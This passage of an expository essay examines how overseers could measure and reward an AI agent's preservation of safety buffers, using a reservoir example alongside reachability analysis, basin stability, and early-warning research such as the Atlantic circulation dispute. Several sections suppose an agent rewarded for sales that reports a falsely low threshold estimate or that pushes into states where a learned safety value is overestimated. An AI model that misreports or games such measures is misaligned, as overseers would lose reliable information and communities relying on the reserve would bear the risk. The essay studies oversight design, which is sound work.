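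Even a correct estimate may leave out some of the buffer's uses. The reservoir agent could be right that supply works at 26 units and still cut off a village whose pipe draws water at 33, or use up water above 30 that firefighters might rely on. Some thresholds are legal instead of physical. Margolis and Nævdal (2004), in *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems*, give the example of the US Clean Air Act, under which local authorities risk losing control over economic development policy if pollution exceeds a federal limit. An agent that modelled only the physical effects of pollution would miss that threshold.

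### A floor based on the overseers' uncertainty

The overseers could set a floor at 40, the highest level at which they think supply might fail, and keep it there whatever the agent believes. Resource economists call this a safe minimum standard. *Safe Minimum Standard (SMS)* (Nævdal, 2013) defines it as a rule to choose only from the actions that carry no risk of catastrophe. The idea goes back to 1952, and many economists have objected that nobody could derive it from ordinary cost-benefit calculations.

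Margolis and Nævdal derive it for a pollutant that builds up and slowly decays. Up to a certain level there is no risk. Beyond that level, a catastrophe may happen at any time, and its probability rises with the amount of pollution. Let k be the permanent cut in emissions needed to stay at the edge of the risky zone. Staying there is the best policy if

A ≥ ck²/2 + ckr(r + δ)/λ₁

where A is the yearly cost of living with the catastrophe, c sets the cost of cutting emissions, r is the discount rate and δ is the rate of decay. The symbol λ₁ stands for how steeply the risk begins to rise beyond the edge. The first term is the yearly cost of staying at the edge, and the second grows without limit as λ₁ approaches zero. Overseers don't need exact values for A and λ₁. If the lowest plausible values of both satisfy the condition, the floor is justified. But if the risk begins gradually enough, crossing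 the edge slightly is worth it.

The same distinction applies to the reservoir. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 40, the first unit below 40 carries a 5 per cent risk. A floor at 40 is then right as long as collapse costs at least 20, and the overseers needn't know how much more. Suppose instead they think 30 is the most likely threshold, with the probability falling steadily to zero at 20 and 40. The first unit below 40 now carries a risk of only 0.5 per cent, so at a collapse cost of 100 the best stopping point is 39. Margolis and Nævdal suggest that when the edge is uncertain, managers can use its safest possible location. But their condition is then harder to meet, because averaging over many possible edges makes the risk begin more gradually. In this example a slightly strict floor does little harm, since setting it at 40 instead of 39 gives up only one sale.

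If the agent is right about the threshold, a floor at 40 leaves 14 units unsold, or about a week and a half of normal sales. This loss occurs only once, because weekly sales can continue at 10 units. The floor also works if the agent is mistaken or dishonest, but the overseers would have to raise it to 50 to allow for dry weeks.

### Disclosure of the agent's estimate

Overseers could instead require the agent to report where it thinks the threshold is and how it knows. If the report convinced them, they could lower the floor. But an agent rewarded for sales benefits from a low estimate, accurate or not, and the overseers cannot test the estimate directly without lowering the stock.

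How much they would have to trust the report depends on the cost of collapse. Suppose they think it is correct with probability q, and otherwise they keep their original belief, under which selling down to 26 causes collapse 70 per cent of the time. The sales are worth at most 14, so accepting the report makes sense only if

(1 − q) × 0.7 × collapse cost ≤ 14

With a collapse cost of 15, even a worthless report passes this test. With a cost of 990, the overseers would need to be about 98 per cent sure that the report was correct. A record of accurate forecasts at high stock levels could hardly make them that confident, because the fish models in the simulation by Boettiger and colleagues also fitted the observed data well. Overseers should therefore ask for evidence they can check separately, such as a survey of the intake pipe. Disclosure is still useful when it doesn't lower the floor,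 because it would show the overseers that the agent had left out dry weeks or the village's pipe.

### A charge for each new low

The third remedy is to charge the agent whenever it takes the stock below its previous lowest level, m. The overseers can base the charge on their own beliefs by setting it to the collapse cost divided by (m − 20). With a collapse cost of 15, the charge for the next unit is 0.75 at 40, 1 at 35 and 2.5 at 26. An agent that is certain the threshold lies below 26 sees no danger at 35, but it has no reason to continue because the charge equals the price.

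Unlike a floor, the charge allows exceptions. If scarcity raised the price of a unit to 2, the agent would draw the reserve down to about 28. Adding the charges unit by unit also removes the advantage of a large draw, since taking 20 units at once from 40 would incur about 54 in charges and bring in only 20 in sales. With a collapse cost of 990, the first unit below 40 would cost 49.5, so the charge would work almost like a floor.

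The charge has to apply even if nothing fails. If the overseers refunded it whenever supply survived, it would become a collapse penalty again, and an agent that was sure of its estimate of the threshold would ignore it. The drawback is that a correct and honest agent is also charged for risks that don't exist, and leaves some safe water unsold.

A penalty for new lows protects only the water below the previous record low. Once the stock has fallen to 35, the agent can refill the reservoir and drain it to 35 again without penalty. This is reasonable for learning about a fixed threshold, because returning to 35 reveals no new information and adds no new risk. But it doesn't protect against the next dry week. If a drought pushes the stock to 28 and supply survives, the agent can later return to 28 without penalty, even though the reservoir is no better prepared for another drought. To preserve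 the reserve above the record low, the overseers would still need a higher floor or a buffer term.

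## How can the remaining buffer be calculated from a model of the system?

Overseers with a good model of the system can calculate the number that a buffer term rewards. We assume for now that they know how the stock changes and that supply fails below 30 units. They still have to choose what to calculate, because the remaining buffer could mean the distance to the threshold, the distance to the point of no return, the outcome of the worst plausible shock, or the share of shocks that the system would survive.

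In the reservoir example, the town must now receive at least 8 units in every week that isn't dry, so the agent can't preserve the stock simply by cutting customers off. A blocked channel can now also cut the inflow from 10 units a week to 5, so the state is a pair of numbers, the stock and the inflow.

### The margin and the viability kernel

The margin is the easiest to calculate:

margin = stock − 30

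A full reservoir has a margin of 70 whether or not the channel is blocked. But if the channel is blocked, the stock falls by 3 units a week even when the agent sells only the town's minimum, and supply fails in the 24th week. If nobody can clear the channel, the agent cannot prevent this.

The viability kernel leaves out such doomed states. It is the set of states from which some policy can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. If K is the set of all states within the limits, then

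Viab(K) = all states in K from which some policy keeps every later state in K

and the buffer is the distance from the present state to the nearest state outside Viab(K). For a reservoir whose channel nobody can clear, the kernel contains every stock of at least 30 with an inflow of at least 8. A stock of 90 with the normal inflow is 60 units of water from the edge, but only 2 units a week of inflow from it. Overseers who want a single distance have to decide how much water is equivalent to a unit of weekly inflow.

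The kernel also depends on what people can repair. If a crew could clear the channel in ten weeks, the reservoir would lose 30 units in the meantime, so it would need at least 60 when the blockage began. A full reservoir would be safe, but one at 50 would still fail despite its margin of 20.

*The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience* (Martin, 2004) found the same pattern in a model of a lake. The lake's manager wants phosphorus to stay below a limit, and the farmers around the lake need to release enough phosphorus to make a profit. Laws and farming methods change slowly, so the farmers can reduce their releases only at a limited rate. Some states met both conditions but were certain to break one later. The faster the releases could fall, the larger the kernel became.

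### The worst-case safety value

These kernels leave out shocks such as dry weeks. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, includes them by treating the calculation as a game. The agent tries to keep the system away from failure, and an imaginary opponent chooses the disturbances that push it closer. The result is the smallest future margin under the best control and the worst disturbance. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, use a version that works in steps:

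V(x, k) = min { margin(x), max over actions of min over disturbances of V(next state, k + 1) }

Here x is the state and k is the week. In the final week, V is the margin, and the calculation works backwards from there.

Suppose the coming year may contain up to three dry weeks, and each removes 5 units. The agent does best by selling only what the town needs, and the worst disturbance is three dry weeks in a row at the start, before the stock can grow. With the normal inflow, V = stock − 45, so V is 45 when the stock is 90, 5 when it is 50, and −14 when it is 31. If V is negative, the worst sequence would end supply whatever the agent did.

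Without disturbances, the method identifies the viable states. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) explains that the states with a value of at least zero are then those from which some control can avoid failure for the chosen period. A longer period can lower the value. For example, a full reservoir with a permanently blocked channel has a value of 34 over ten weeks but a negative value over a year.

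### The share of shocks from which the system returns

A worst case takes no account of how likely each shock is. Basin stability does, by measuring the share of random shocks from which a system returns to its desired state. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, define it as

S = volume of (B ∩ Q) / volume of Q

where B is the basin of attraction, meaning all the states from which the system returns, and Q is the range of states to which a shock might push it. They estimate S by starting a simulation from many random points in Q and counting how many return.

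Their simplest example is a forest that helps to produce its own rain. It regrows if tree cover stays above a critical level and otherwise turns into savanna. If a drier climate raised the critical level from 20 to 60 per cent cover, the forest would recover from 40 per cent of possible starting levels of cover, down from 80 per cent. It would still recover from a small loss of trees exactly as fast as before, so measuring recovery speed near the normal state would not reveal the change.

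The original definition describes the desired state, not the present one. If the agent always sells 8 units a week, the reservoir refills from any stock of at least 30, so S is 70 per cent over all stocks from 0 to 100. S is the same whether the stock is now 90 or 31. To measure the present buffer, overseers have to apply the shocks to the present stock. If a shock is equally likely to remove any amount from 0 to 80 units, a stock of 90 would recover from 75 per cent of shocks. The result also depends on the agent's rule, because if the agent sold 10 units a week, the stock would never regain what it had lost.

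### Where the measures disagree

The table compares four states of the reservoir. The last one has a permanently blocked channel.

| Measure | Stock 90 | Stock 50 | Stock 31 | Stock 100, channel blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 60 | 20 | 1 | 70 |
| Distance to the kernel's edge, in units of stock | 60 | 20 | 1 | outside the kernel |
| Worst-case value over a year | 45 | 5 | −14 | below 0 |
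| Share of shocks from which it returns | 75% | 25% | 1% | 0% |

The full reservoir with a blocked channel has the largest margin, but it is the only one that will fail without a further shock. An agent rewarded for its margin would get the most reward there, at least for the first few weeks. The kernel is calculated for a future with no dry weeks, so a stock of 31 is just inside it even though its worst-case value is negative.

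A rare shock can also lower the worst-case value sharply while barely changing the share of shocks survived. Suppose that one shock in a hundred jams the outlet open and drains the reservoir. At a stock of 90, the share falls only from 75 to 74 per cent, while the worst-case value drops from 45 to −30. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) looks for the weakest disturbance that can tip a system, which shows where the basin is thinnest. If collapse is irreversible, overseers have good reason to consider this disturbance as well as the average. But the worst case must be limited to a chosen range of shocks, because if that range includes destruction of the dam, every stock is equally unsafe.

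### Adding recovery time and cost

None of these measures shows how long the town would be short of water after a shock. Martin adds this by defining resilience as the inverse of the cost of restoration:

resilience = 1 / (lowest cost of restoration after the worst anticipated shock)

Resilience can be measured as the inverse of the "time of crisis", the time that the system spends outside its limits. Suppose the town wants a stock of at least 50 units, and a shock may remove up to 30. From 90, the worst shock leaves 60, so there is no crisis and resilience is infinite. From 70, it leaves 40, and at a gain of 2 units a week the stock needs five weeks to get back to 50, so resilience is 1/5. From 55, it leaves 25, by which point supply has already failed, so resilience is zero.

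The result depends on whose losses the calculation includes. If the agent stopped supplying the town, the reservoir could recover from 40 to 50 in one week instead of five. Martin's lake involves the same trade-off. When farmers could accept no loss, the best policy reduced phosphorus only to the level at which they broke even. When they could accept a temporary loss, it reduced phosphorus further, and the water cleared sooner.

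Time of crisis also differs from recovery time, which *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience* (2018) measures until the system is back within its limits for good. If the stock spends two weeks below 50, six weeks above it and another two below, then stays above 50, the time of crisis is four weeks and the recovery time is ten.

*Resilience* (2026) points out that slow recovery is dangerous partly because another shock may arrive first. A reservoir that falls from 90 to 50 needs 20 weeks to refill to 90 if the town keeps its supply. During the first nine of those weeks, a second loss of 40 units would end supply. The calculation can include this risk by counting only shocks from which the system returns by a deadline. With a deadline of 20 weeks, the share of shocks that count for a stock of 90 drops from 75 to 50 per cent.

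### Resilience basins

A shock need not be a sudden loss of stock. Bien, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Resilience basins of complex systems*, extend basin stability to any adverse event that a modeller can describe with numbers, including lasting changes such as a blocked channel. The modeller chooses a measure of performance, the events to consider, the possible responses and the conditions that count as sufficient recovery. The resilience basin of a response is the set of events from which it gives the system some chance of recovering sufficiently. The resilience score is

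R(r) = ∫ α(i, r) ρ(i) di

where i is an event, r is the response, α is the probability of sufficient recovery and ρ is the weight given to each event. If the weights add up to 1, R is the overall probability of recovery.

For the reservoir, suppose each event combines a loss of 0 to 80 units with a lasting inflow cut of 0 to 5 units a week, with all combinations equally likely. From a stock of 90, the reservoir survives if the loss is at most 60 and the cut at most 2, so R = 0.30. Ten more units of water would raise R only to 0.35. Adding a crew that can restore the inflow within ten weeks would instead raise R to 0.64. Overseers can therefore use R, unlike the margin, to compare a stored reserve with the ability to repair.

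Bien and colleagues applied the method to simulated local power grids, each with 99 households and one node that supplied outside power. Between 1 and 99 of the households installed solar panels, which produced 0.1 to 10 times as much electricity as those households used. Too much solar power could overload the lines and cause local blackouts. A grid counted as recovering sufficiently if its average shortfall over 60 days was no worse than one household going unserved for one day a year.

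With stronger power lines, R eventually reached 1, but only at about 100 times the original line capacity. With household batteries, R levelled off at about 0.7, even with enough storage for about 100 days of the grid's demand. Batteries can smooth out peaks and dips, but they fill up if the panels keep producing more than the lines can carry away. The blocked reservoir has the opposite problem, because a lasting deficit eventually empties any store.

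The figure of 0.7 also depends on how events are weighted. With large batteries, the basin covered roughly the half of the events in which panels produced up to five times what their owners used. Bien and colleagues gave milder events more weight, so this half counted for about 0.7. With equal weights, it would have counted for about 0.5. They warn that their model is too simple for conclusions about real grids.

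### Redundant parts and the choice of shocks

Suppose the reservoir has a second pump, and either pump can supply the town alone. The second pump doesn't change the margin, and it doesn't change the share of shocks survived if shocks only remove water. But if 10 per cent of shocks also destroyed a pump, a reservoir at 90 would still survive 75 per cent of shocks with two pumps, and 67.5 per cent with one.

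For a system with many parts, the calculation has to include shocks that hit several parts at once. *Multi-node basin stability in complex dynamical networks* (2016) estimates how many parts of a network must be disturbed simultaneously before the network's ability to recover drops significantly. It tests the method on a simple model of the British power grid.

| Measure | Stored reserves | Redundant parts | Recovery capacity |
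|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | yes | no | no |
| Distance to the kernel's edge | yes | if the state includes working parts | whether recovery is possible, but not how fast |
| Worst-case value | yes | if disturbances can break parts | if the period is long enough |
| Share of shocks | if shocks start from the present state | if shocks can break parts | whether the system returns; speed only with a deadline |
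| Restoration cost | yes | if shocks can break parts | yes |
| Resilience score | yes | if events include broken parts | if the conditions include time or cost |

A measure can cover all three kinds of buffer only after someone chooses the shocks and limits, and a poor choice can make the result meaningless. In *Power grid stability under perturbation of single nodes* (2018), simplified grids with identical nodes returned to normal after every shock in the chosen range. An earlier study of a similar grid had used frequency shocks about 100 times larger. A strong grid and a weaker one both score 100 per cent if they survive every shock in the range, so the score can't be used to tell them apart.

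### How the cost of calculation grows

Calculating the margin takes one subtraction, however complicated the rest of the system is. The viability kernel and the worst-case value take much more computation, because the usual methods divide each state variable into steps and calculate a result for every combination. With 81 steps per variable, three variables give 531,441 combinations and six give about 280 billion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) concludes that this exponential growth makes direct calculation intractable in most cases.

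Estimating basin stability does not require the grid. With T random shocks, the standard error of the estimated share S from which the system recovers is √(S(1 − S)/T), so 500 simulations keep it below 2.3 percentage points whatever the number of variables. Each simulation still takes longer in a larger system, and random sampling can miss rare dangers. If one shock in a thousand is fatal, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of the 500 simulations will include a fatal shock.

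Neural networks can now approximate the worst-case value without a grid. The best-known method, DeepReach, trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at randomly chosen states. According to *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026), researchers have demonstrated DeepReach on systems with up to ten variables. Feng and colleagues reached 80 variables on a test system with a known exact solution, where their network misclassified about 2.1 per cent of failing states as successful. That system has an exact solution because it splits into simple parts, so the result doesn't show that 80-variable systems in general are now manageable.

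In a task where a simulated drone described by 13 variables had to fly through a gate, their network classed 3.73 per cent of states as safe. A statistical test confirmed a region covering 3.65 per cent of states, in which no more than 1 per cent led to failure. A safe region this small is plausible, because gravity makes failure unavoidable from most random starting states. A reinforcement-learning method classed 68 per cent of states as safe on the same task, but the test confirmed none of that region.

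### Approximation errors when an agent acts on the result

A learned value with a small average error can still be unsafe if the agent seeks out states where the error is large. With up to three dry weeks a year, the lowest safe stock is 45. Suppose the learned value is 5 units too high at stocks from 40 to 44 and exact everywhere else. Averaged over all whole-number stocks from 30 to 100, the error is about a third of a unit. But an agent that keeps selling while the learned value is at least zero will reduce the stock to 40, where three dry weeks would end supply.

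Choosing between plans has a similar effect. If an agent compares 100 equally good plans, and each buffer estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 units, the estimate for the plan that looks best will be about 12.5 units too high on average. This error grows with the number of plans compared.

*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such errors in a simulated chase between two aircraft. DeepReach classed only 0.22 per cent of unsafe states as safe. The researchers then used DeepReach as a safety filter, which takes over the controls only when the learned value falls to zero or below. Of the flights that started in states the exact solution had shown to be safe, 4.6 per cent still ended in a collision, compared with 17.8 per cent without a filter. A likely reason is that the filter waits until the aircraft reaches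 the edge of the safe region, where a small error matters most.

ConDR addresses this by training the network to overestimate danger. Ordinary training penalises values that are too high and too low equally, while ConDR pushes the learned value slightly below the true one. This eliminated collisions in the same test, and the filter intervened about as often as before. DeepReach could also avoid every collision by intervening earlier, but it then intervened at least 60 per cent more often than ConDR. Against a stronger opponent in a six-variable version of the chase, 7.8 per cent of ConDR flights still collided.

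A guaranteed limit on the error is more useful to overseers than a low average error. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) derives a number ε such that the true value is always within ε of the learned one. Overseers can subtract ε from every learned value before the agent acts on it. With ε = 5, the reservoir agent would stop at 50 instead of 40. This keeps 5 units more than necessary, but the supply lasts through the three dry weeks.

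The guarantee still assumes that the model is right and that the agent knows the present state. If the gauge reads 48 but may be wrong by 4 units, the calculated value is 3, while the true value could be −1. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, show that a fixed safety allowance doesn't solve this well. The uncertainty changes as new measurements arrive, so an allowance large enough for the worst moments is larger than necessary when the estimate is accurate. They include the uncertainty in the state, and the unsafe region grows as the uncertainty does. In their simulations, this nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred when the filter treated the estimate as exact.

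## How well can the remaining buffer be estimated from observation alone?

Suppose the overseers have no reliable model of the system, only a record of past readings. They can read the stock from a gauge, but they can't work out the margin unless they know where the threshold is. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of an approaching threshold in how a system fluctuates. The main one is critical slowing down, the tendency of a system to recover more slowly from small shocks near many thresholds.

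A lake's fish stock illustrates the cause. The stock has a normal level, to which it returns after a small loss, and a lower tipping level, below which it dies out. Net growth is zero at both levels and positive in between. If pollution gradually brings the two levels closer together, growth between them rises less before falling back to zero, so the stock takes longer to replace the same small loss. When the levels meet, no stable stock is left and the population collapses. Mathematicians call this a saddle-node or fold bifurcation.

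### From slow recovery to a statistical signal

Small shocks happen all the time, so slow recovery leaves traces in ordinary readings. Let xₜ be the stock's deviation from its normal level in week t. The simplest description is a first-order autoregressive model:

xₜ₊₁ = φxₜ + εₜ

where φ is the share of a deviation that remains a week later and εₜ is a new random shock. If the shocks have variance s², then

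correlation between one week's reading and the next (autocorrelation) = φ

variance of the readings = s² / (1 − φ²)

If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, 5.8 tonnes of an 8-tonne loss remain after three weeks, instead of 1 tonne. The variance also rises, from 1.3s² to 5.3s², even though the shocks are no larger, because their effects last longer and accumulate.

These figures show that the lake has become less stable, but not how much buffer is left, because they are compatible with models that give different estimates. The recovery rate, −ln φ, has dropped to 15 per cent of its old value. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) uses a fold model, in which this rate is proportional to the square root of the distance between the present pressure on the system and the critical pressure. Only 2.3 per cent of the original distance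 would then remain. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) describes simple ocean models that lose stability through a Hopf bifurcation, where the recovery rate falls in direct proportion to the distance, so 15 per cent would remain.

A change in φ also takes time to detect. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give the standard error of a measured autocorrelation as √((1 − φ²)/n) for n readings, and count a rise as detected only if it exceeds the combined uncertainty of the old and new values. At 95 per cent confidence, detecting a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 takes about 41 readings in each of the two periods, while detecting a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 takes about 1,070. If an agent caused that smaller loss of stability, overseers taking weekly readings would need about 20 years to confirm it.

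### False alarms and missed collapses

The method is attractive because it seems to need no detailed model. Lohmann cites *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Marten Scheffer and colleagues, 2009) for the view that such signals are "universal" precursors of tipping. Some tests on ancient data have looked impressive. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) reports an "excellent prediction" of the shift from a tropical to an icehouse climate about 34 million years ago, made in hindsight from Pacific sediment.

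However, tests on records that are known to end in a collapse cannot show how often the method gives a false alarm. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured both false alarms and missed warnings. They used three records: a simulated population heading for a crash, a laboratory population of water fleas that experimenters had driven towards a crash, and an Antarctic ice-core record of an ancient glaciation event. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a fold. They then simulated 500 records from each model and checked whether a rising trend in variance could distinguish the two groups. They also tried a more demanding method, which compares how well the two models fit each record.

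| Record | Readings | Collapses detected at 5% false alarms: variance | The same: model comparison | False alarms at 90% detection: variance | The same: model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, rising variance was about as informative as a random guess. Model comparison did much better and made no errors on the longest record. These conditions were favourable because every simulated collapse really was a fold with a steady approach.

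Even the best result for variance would be hard to act on. If five lakes in a hundred were deteriorating, a method that detects 25 per cent of them and raises false alarms for 5 per cent of the others would produce about four false alarms for every true one.

Evidence from real ecosystems is limited. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that data of the required length and quality are rarely available, and that a large meta-analysis seldom detected threshold-type responses. According to *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025), machine-learning detectors can find tipping points in artificial data, but researchers have scarcely tested them on real data.

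### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

The most prominent attempt to forecast from these signals concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north at the surface and cold water south at depth. Instruments have monitored it continuously only since 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used a substitute, or "fingerprint". They took the sea-surface temperature of the subpolar North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 and subtracted twice the global average change. The variance and autocorrelation of this record had been above their baseline range since about 1970. The researchers fitted the fold model to the record and estimated that the circulation would reach its tipping point around 2057.

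The 95 per cent interval was 2034 to 2128 in the preprint and 2025 to 2095 in the published article. An *Author Correction* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2025) changed it to 2037 to 2109. A reviewer quoted in the journal's *Peer Review File* supported publication but thought it ill-advised to state "around 2057". The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf judged that great uncertainty remained, but that the study added to the evidence that the tipping point is closer than scientists had assumed a few years earlier.

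Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, ran the same fitting method on simulated data from a system that cannot tip. It produced a collapse date every time. Extrapolating the autocorrelation produced one in about three quarters of cases. A third method, which allows for changes in the random shocks, produced one in about half, because any trend line that slopes upward by chance eventually reaches the critical value. They then tried other temperature records and fingerprints for the Atlantic. When they included the uncertainty in the data, the possible collapse dates ranged from 2050 to never.

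In *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*, Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026) replaced the fold model with one that allows a tipping point but doesn't require it. The new model fitted the Atlantic record at least as well and projected a smooth decline with no collapse. When they generated artificial records from the new model, the original method still predicted a collapse around mid-century. They also tested the method's confidence interval on simulated records with known tipping dates. For one combination of settings, the supposed 95 per cent interval almost never contained the true date, and an improved version contained it only 45 per cent of the time. The original method includes a penalty that steers the fit away from some parameter values. Without this penalty, the interval for the Atlantic becomes 2042 to 2834.

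The critics allow that the circulation may be losing stability. Ben-Yami and colleagues consider detecting the slowing much more robust than dating a collapse, and cite an analysis in which the slowing remains significant after allowing for errors in the data. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) also finds declining stability in both observations and climate models. But Morr and colleagues report that after they corrected the original study's temperature averaging and treatment of sea ice, its fingerprint no longer passed the test for increased variance and autocorrelation. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2023), in *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course*, found that the statistical signals before a simulated collapse depended on which years they analysed. They proposed monitoring a physical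 quantity instead, the freshwater that the circulation transports across the Atlantic's southern boundary.

On this evidence, fluctuations can sometimes indicate that a buffer is shrinking, but they give a poor estimate of its size. The lake example suggests that this is because estimating a distance from a recovery rate requires choosing a model, and the data seldom show which model is right.

### Collapses without a warning

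A single large shock can push a healthy system over its threshold, as in Boettiger and Hastings' example of a sudden jump in fishing effort. A chance run of ordinary bad weeks can do the same. The system's ability to recover doesn't have to weaken before either one, so there may be no warning sign to detect.

Chance also limits the warning before a genuine fold. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen simulated a 110-year approach to the threshold, with values fitted to the Atlantic record. A 50-year window gave a reliable variance signal only from about 47 to 16 years before the threshold. Before that period the rise in variance was too small to detect, and after it the system was likely to tip by chance before another full window of data had come in.

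Fast change can leave no time for a warning signal. When Lohmann moved a simulated system quickly through a fold, variance and autocorrelation rose strongly only long after the system had passed the point of no return. A system can also fail solely because conditions change faster than it can adjust, even if the same change would be harmless at a slower pace. An AI agent's own actions may cause such fast change. For example, the reservoir agent that sold 70 units in its first week would have emptied the buffer before anyone could calculate a trend.

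Some systems don't slow down as they approach a threshold. If the reservoir agent sells only the town's minimum, the stock grows by 2 units a week whether it is at 90 or 35, and its fluctuations give no sign that supply fails below 30. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews other exceptions, including systems that collapse without slowing down and systems that slow down but don't collapse. A pattern that signals danger in one system can signal the opposite in another.

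Overseers therefore need to know what kind of system they have before they can interpret the signal. Lohmann calls this a "catch-22" because people use early-warning signals to avoid building a detailed model, but need such a model to interpret them. They may also need one to decide what to measure. In several climate models, for example, the strength of the Atlantic circulation shows no warning signal before the circulation collapses. Lade and Gross (*Early warning signals for critical transitions*, 2011) accept the need for outside knowledge and show that partial information about a system's structure can greatly reduce the data required.

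### Testing recovery on purpose

Overseers can also cause a small shock themselves and time the recovery, which yields information much faster than waiting. Suppose ordinary weekly shocks to the fish stock have a standard deviation of 1 tonne, and the overseers remove 10 tonnes at once. If 10 tonnes is a small part of the stock, one reading a week later gives an estimate of φ with a standard error of 0.1. If φ is 0.5, passive observation would need 75 weekly readings to reach the same precision.

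A drawdown test can also detect a drop in inflow that doesn't show on the gauge. Suppose the reservoir is full at 100 units, the agent sells 8 units a week, and the weekly inflow has fallen from 10 units to 8. The gauge reads 100 before and after the change, because the lost 2 units used to spill over the dam. If the overseers release 10 units, the reservoir stays at 90, whereas with the original inflow it would refill in five weeks.

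The test uses up some of the buffer it measures. At a stock of 50, the reservoir can survive four dry weeks in a row, but after a release of 10 units it can survive only two. A small release also reveals little about large shocks. To find out whether the reservoir could lose 60 units, the overseers would have to take out 60 units. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025) make the same point about hysteresis, or delayed recovery, in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*. Proving hysteresis would mean tipping the system and then restoring it, which is often impossible or unethical.

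Engineers and bank supervisors have several kinds of test, which differ in how much of the real system they use:

- In a generator call-up test, an operator starts a standby generator and checks that it reaches the required output in time. This costs fuel, staff time and some wear, and reveals faults that an idle machine would hide.
- In a restore-from-backup drill, a company rebuilds its data on separate machines and times the process. It needs spare equipment, but the original data are never at risk.
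- In a bank stress test, supervisors describe a hypothetical recession and calculate how much capital each bank would lose. Nobody withdraws any money, so the test is safe and repeatable, but it is a calculated measure and depends on its model.

How often to test depends on how quickly hidden faults build up. Suppose the reservoir's spare pump has a 1 per cent chance of failing unnoticed each week, and staff repair it as soon as a test reveals the fault. The pump is out of order about 2 per cent of the time if they test it every four weeks, and about 22 per cent of the time if they test it once a year. Passing many tests in a row does not rule out a high failure rate. A backup system that fails in 14 per cent of attempts still has a 5 per cent chance of passing 20 consecutive drills.

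### What training requires

A reward has to meet more requirements than a monitoring system, because it supplies numbers that an agent will try to increase. A monitoring system only has to alert people occasionally, and they can investigate before they act.

Overseers must take readings often enough to connect an action with its effect. If they calculate autocorrelation over the last 100 weeks, a lasting change in the agent's policy shows up in full only after 100 weeks. By then, at γ = 0.99, a penalty is discounted to 37 per cent of its nominal size, and the agent has made many other decisions.

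Measurements must also be comparable over time. Ben-Yami and colleagues describe how merging data from successive satellites can raise autocorrelation artificially, and how filling gaps in sparse early records can make variance appear to grow. For example, if a gauge's random errors have the same variance as the fish stock itself, a true autocorrelation of 0.9 is measured as 0.45. Replacing the gauge with a perfect one would double the measured autocorrelation, and the agent would be penalised for a loss of stability that never happened.

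Finally, the readings must stay valid under the agent's own policy. Suppose φ in the lake has risen to 0.9, and the agent uses a fish hatchery to cancel 0.4 of each week's deviation. The measured autocorrelation drops to 0.5, the same as in the healthy lake, but recovery now depends on the hatchery. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because smoothing out fluctuations is part of good management. The agent's policy also determines which conditions appear in the data. In the fishery simulation by Boettiger and colleagues, the tipping point could not be identified from records of well-stocked years, and a cautious agent would produce only such records.

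| Method | Frequent? | Comparable over time? | Valid under the agent's policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock gauge | yes | if the gauge stays the same | for stored reserves only |
| Variance and autocorrelation | readings are, but changes show up late | only with unchanged instruments and processing | no, if the agent smooths fluctuations |
| Extrapolated collapse date | updates are, but they are unreliable | no; it varies with the data and the model | no; it assumes that past pressure continues |
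| Drawdown test | a few times a year | if each test starts at the same level | for shocks up to the size tested |
| Test of a spare part or backup | weekly to yearly | yes | for that part, if the agent can't prepare for the test |
| Stress test by calculation | yes | if the scenario and model stay the same | only if the model covers the new policy |

Variance and autocorrelation are therefore better for alerting overseers than for rewarding an agent. Overseers can use the gauge to reward the agent each week for stored water, and tests to reward it for spare parts and recovery, but the tests are too rare to provide a smooth signal. They could test in a random 5 per cent of weeks and make each reward 20 times larger, which would give the same average reward as weekly testing. The agent would then need about 1,900 weeks of experience, or 37 years, to estimate that average with a standard error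 of 10 per cent. A simulator could provide this experience in minutes, but its simulated recovery would be only as realistic as its model.

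## Do measures of reachability and attainable utility already reward keeping reserves?

AI safety researchers have designed rewards that discourage an agent from closing off options, and a reserve keeps options open. The water behind a dam can go to a buyer, the town or firefighters until someone sells it. If these rewards already protect reserves, overseers may not need a separate buffer term.

Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974, as did Claude Henry separately that year. Suppose a buyer offers a town 12 for 10 units of its reserve today. Next month the same water would sell for only 10, but by then the town will know whether its wells have failed. If they have, which has a 20 per cent chance, the 10 units will be worth 40 to the town. Otherwise its only use for the water is to sell it.

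| Decision | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Sell today | 12 |
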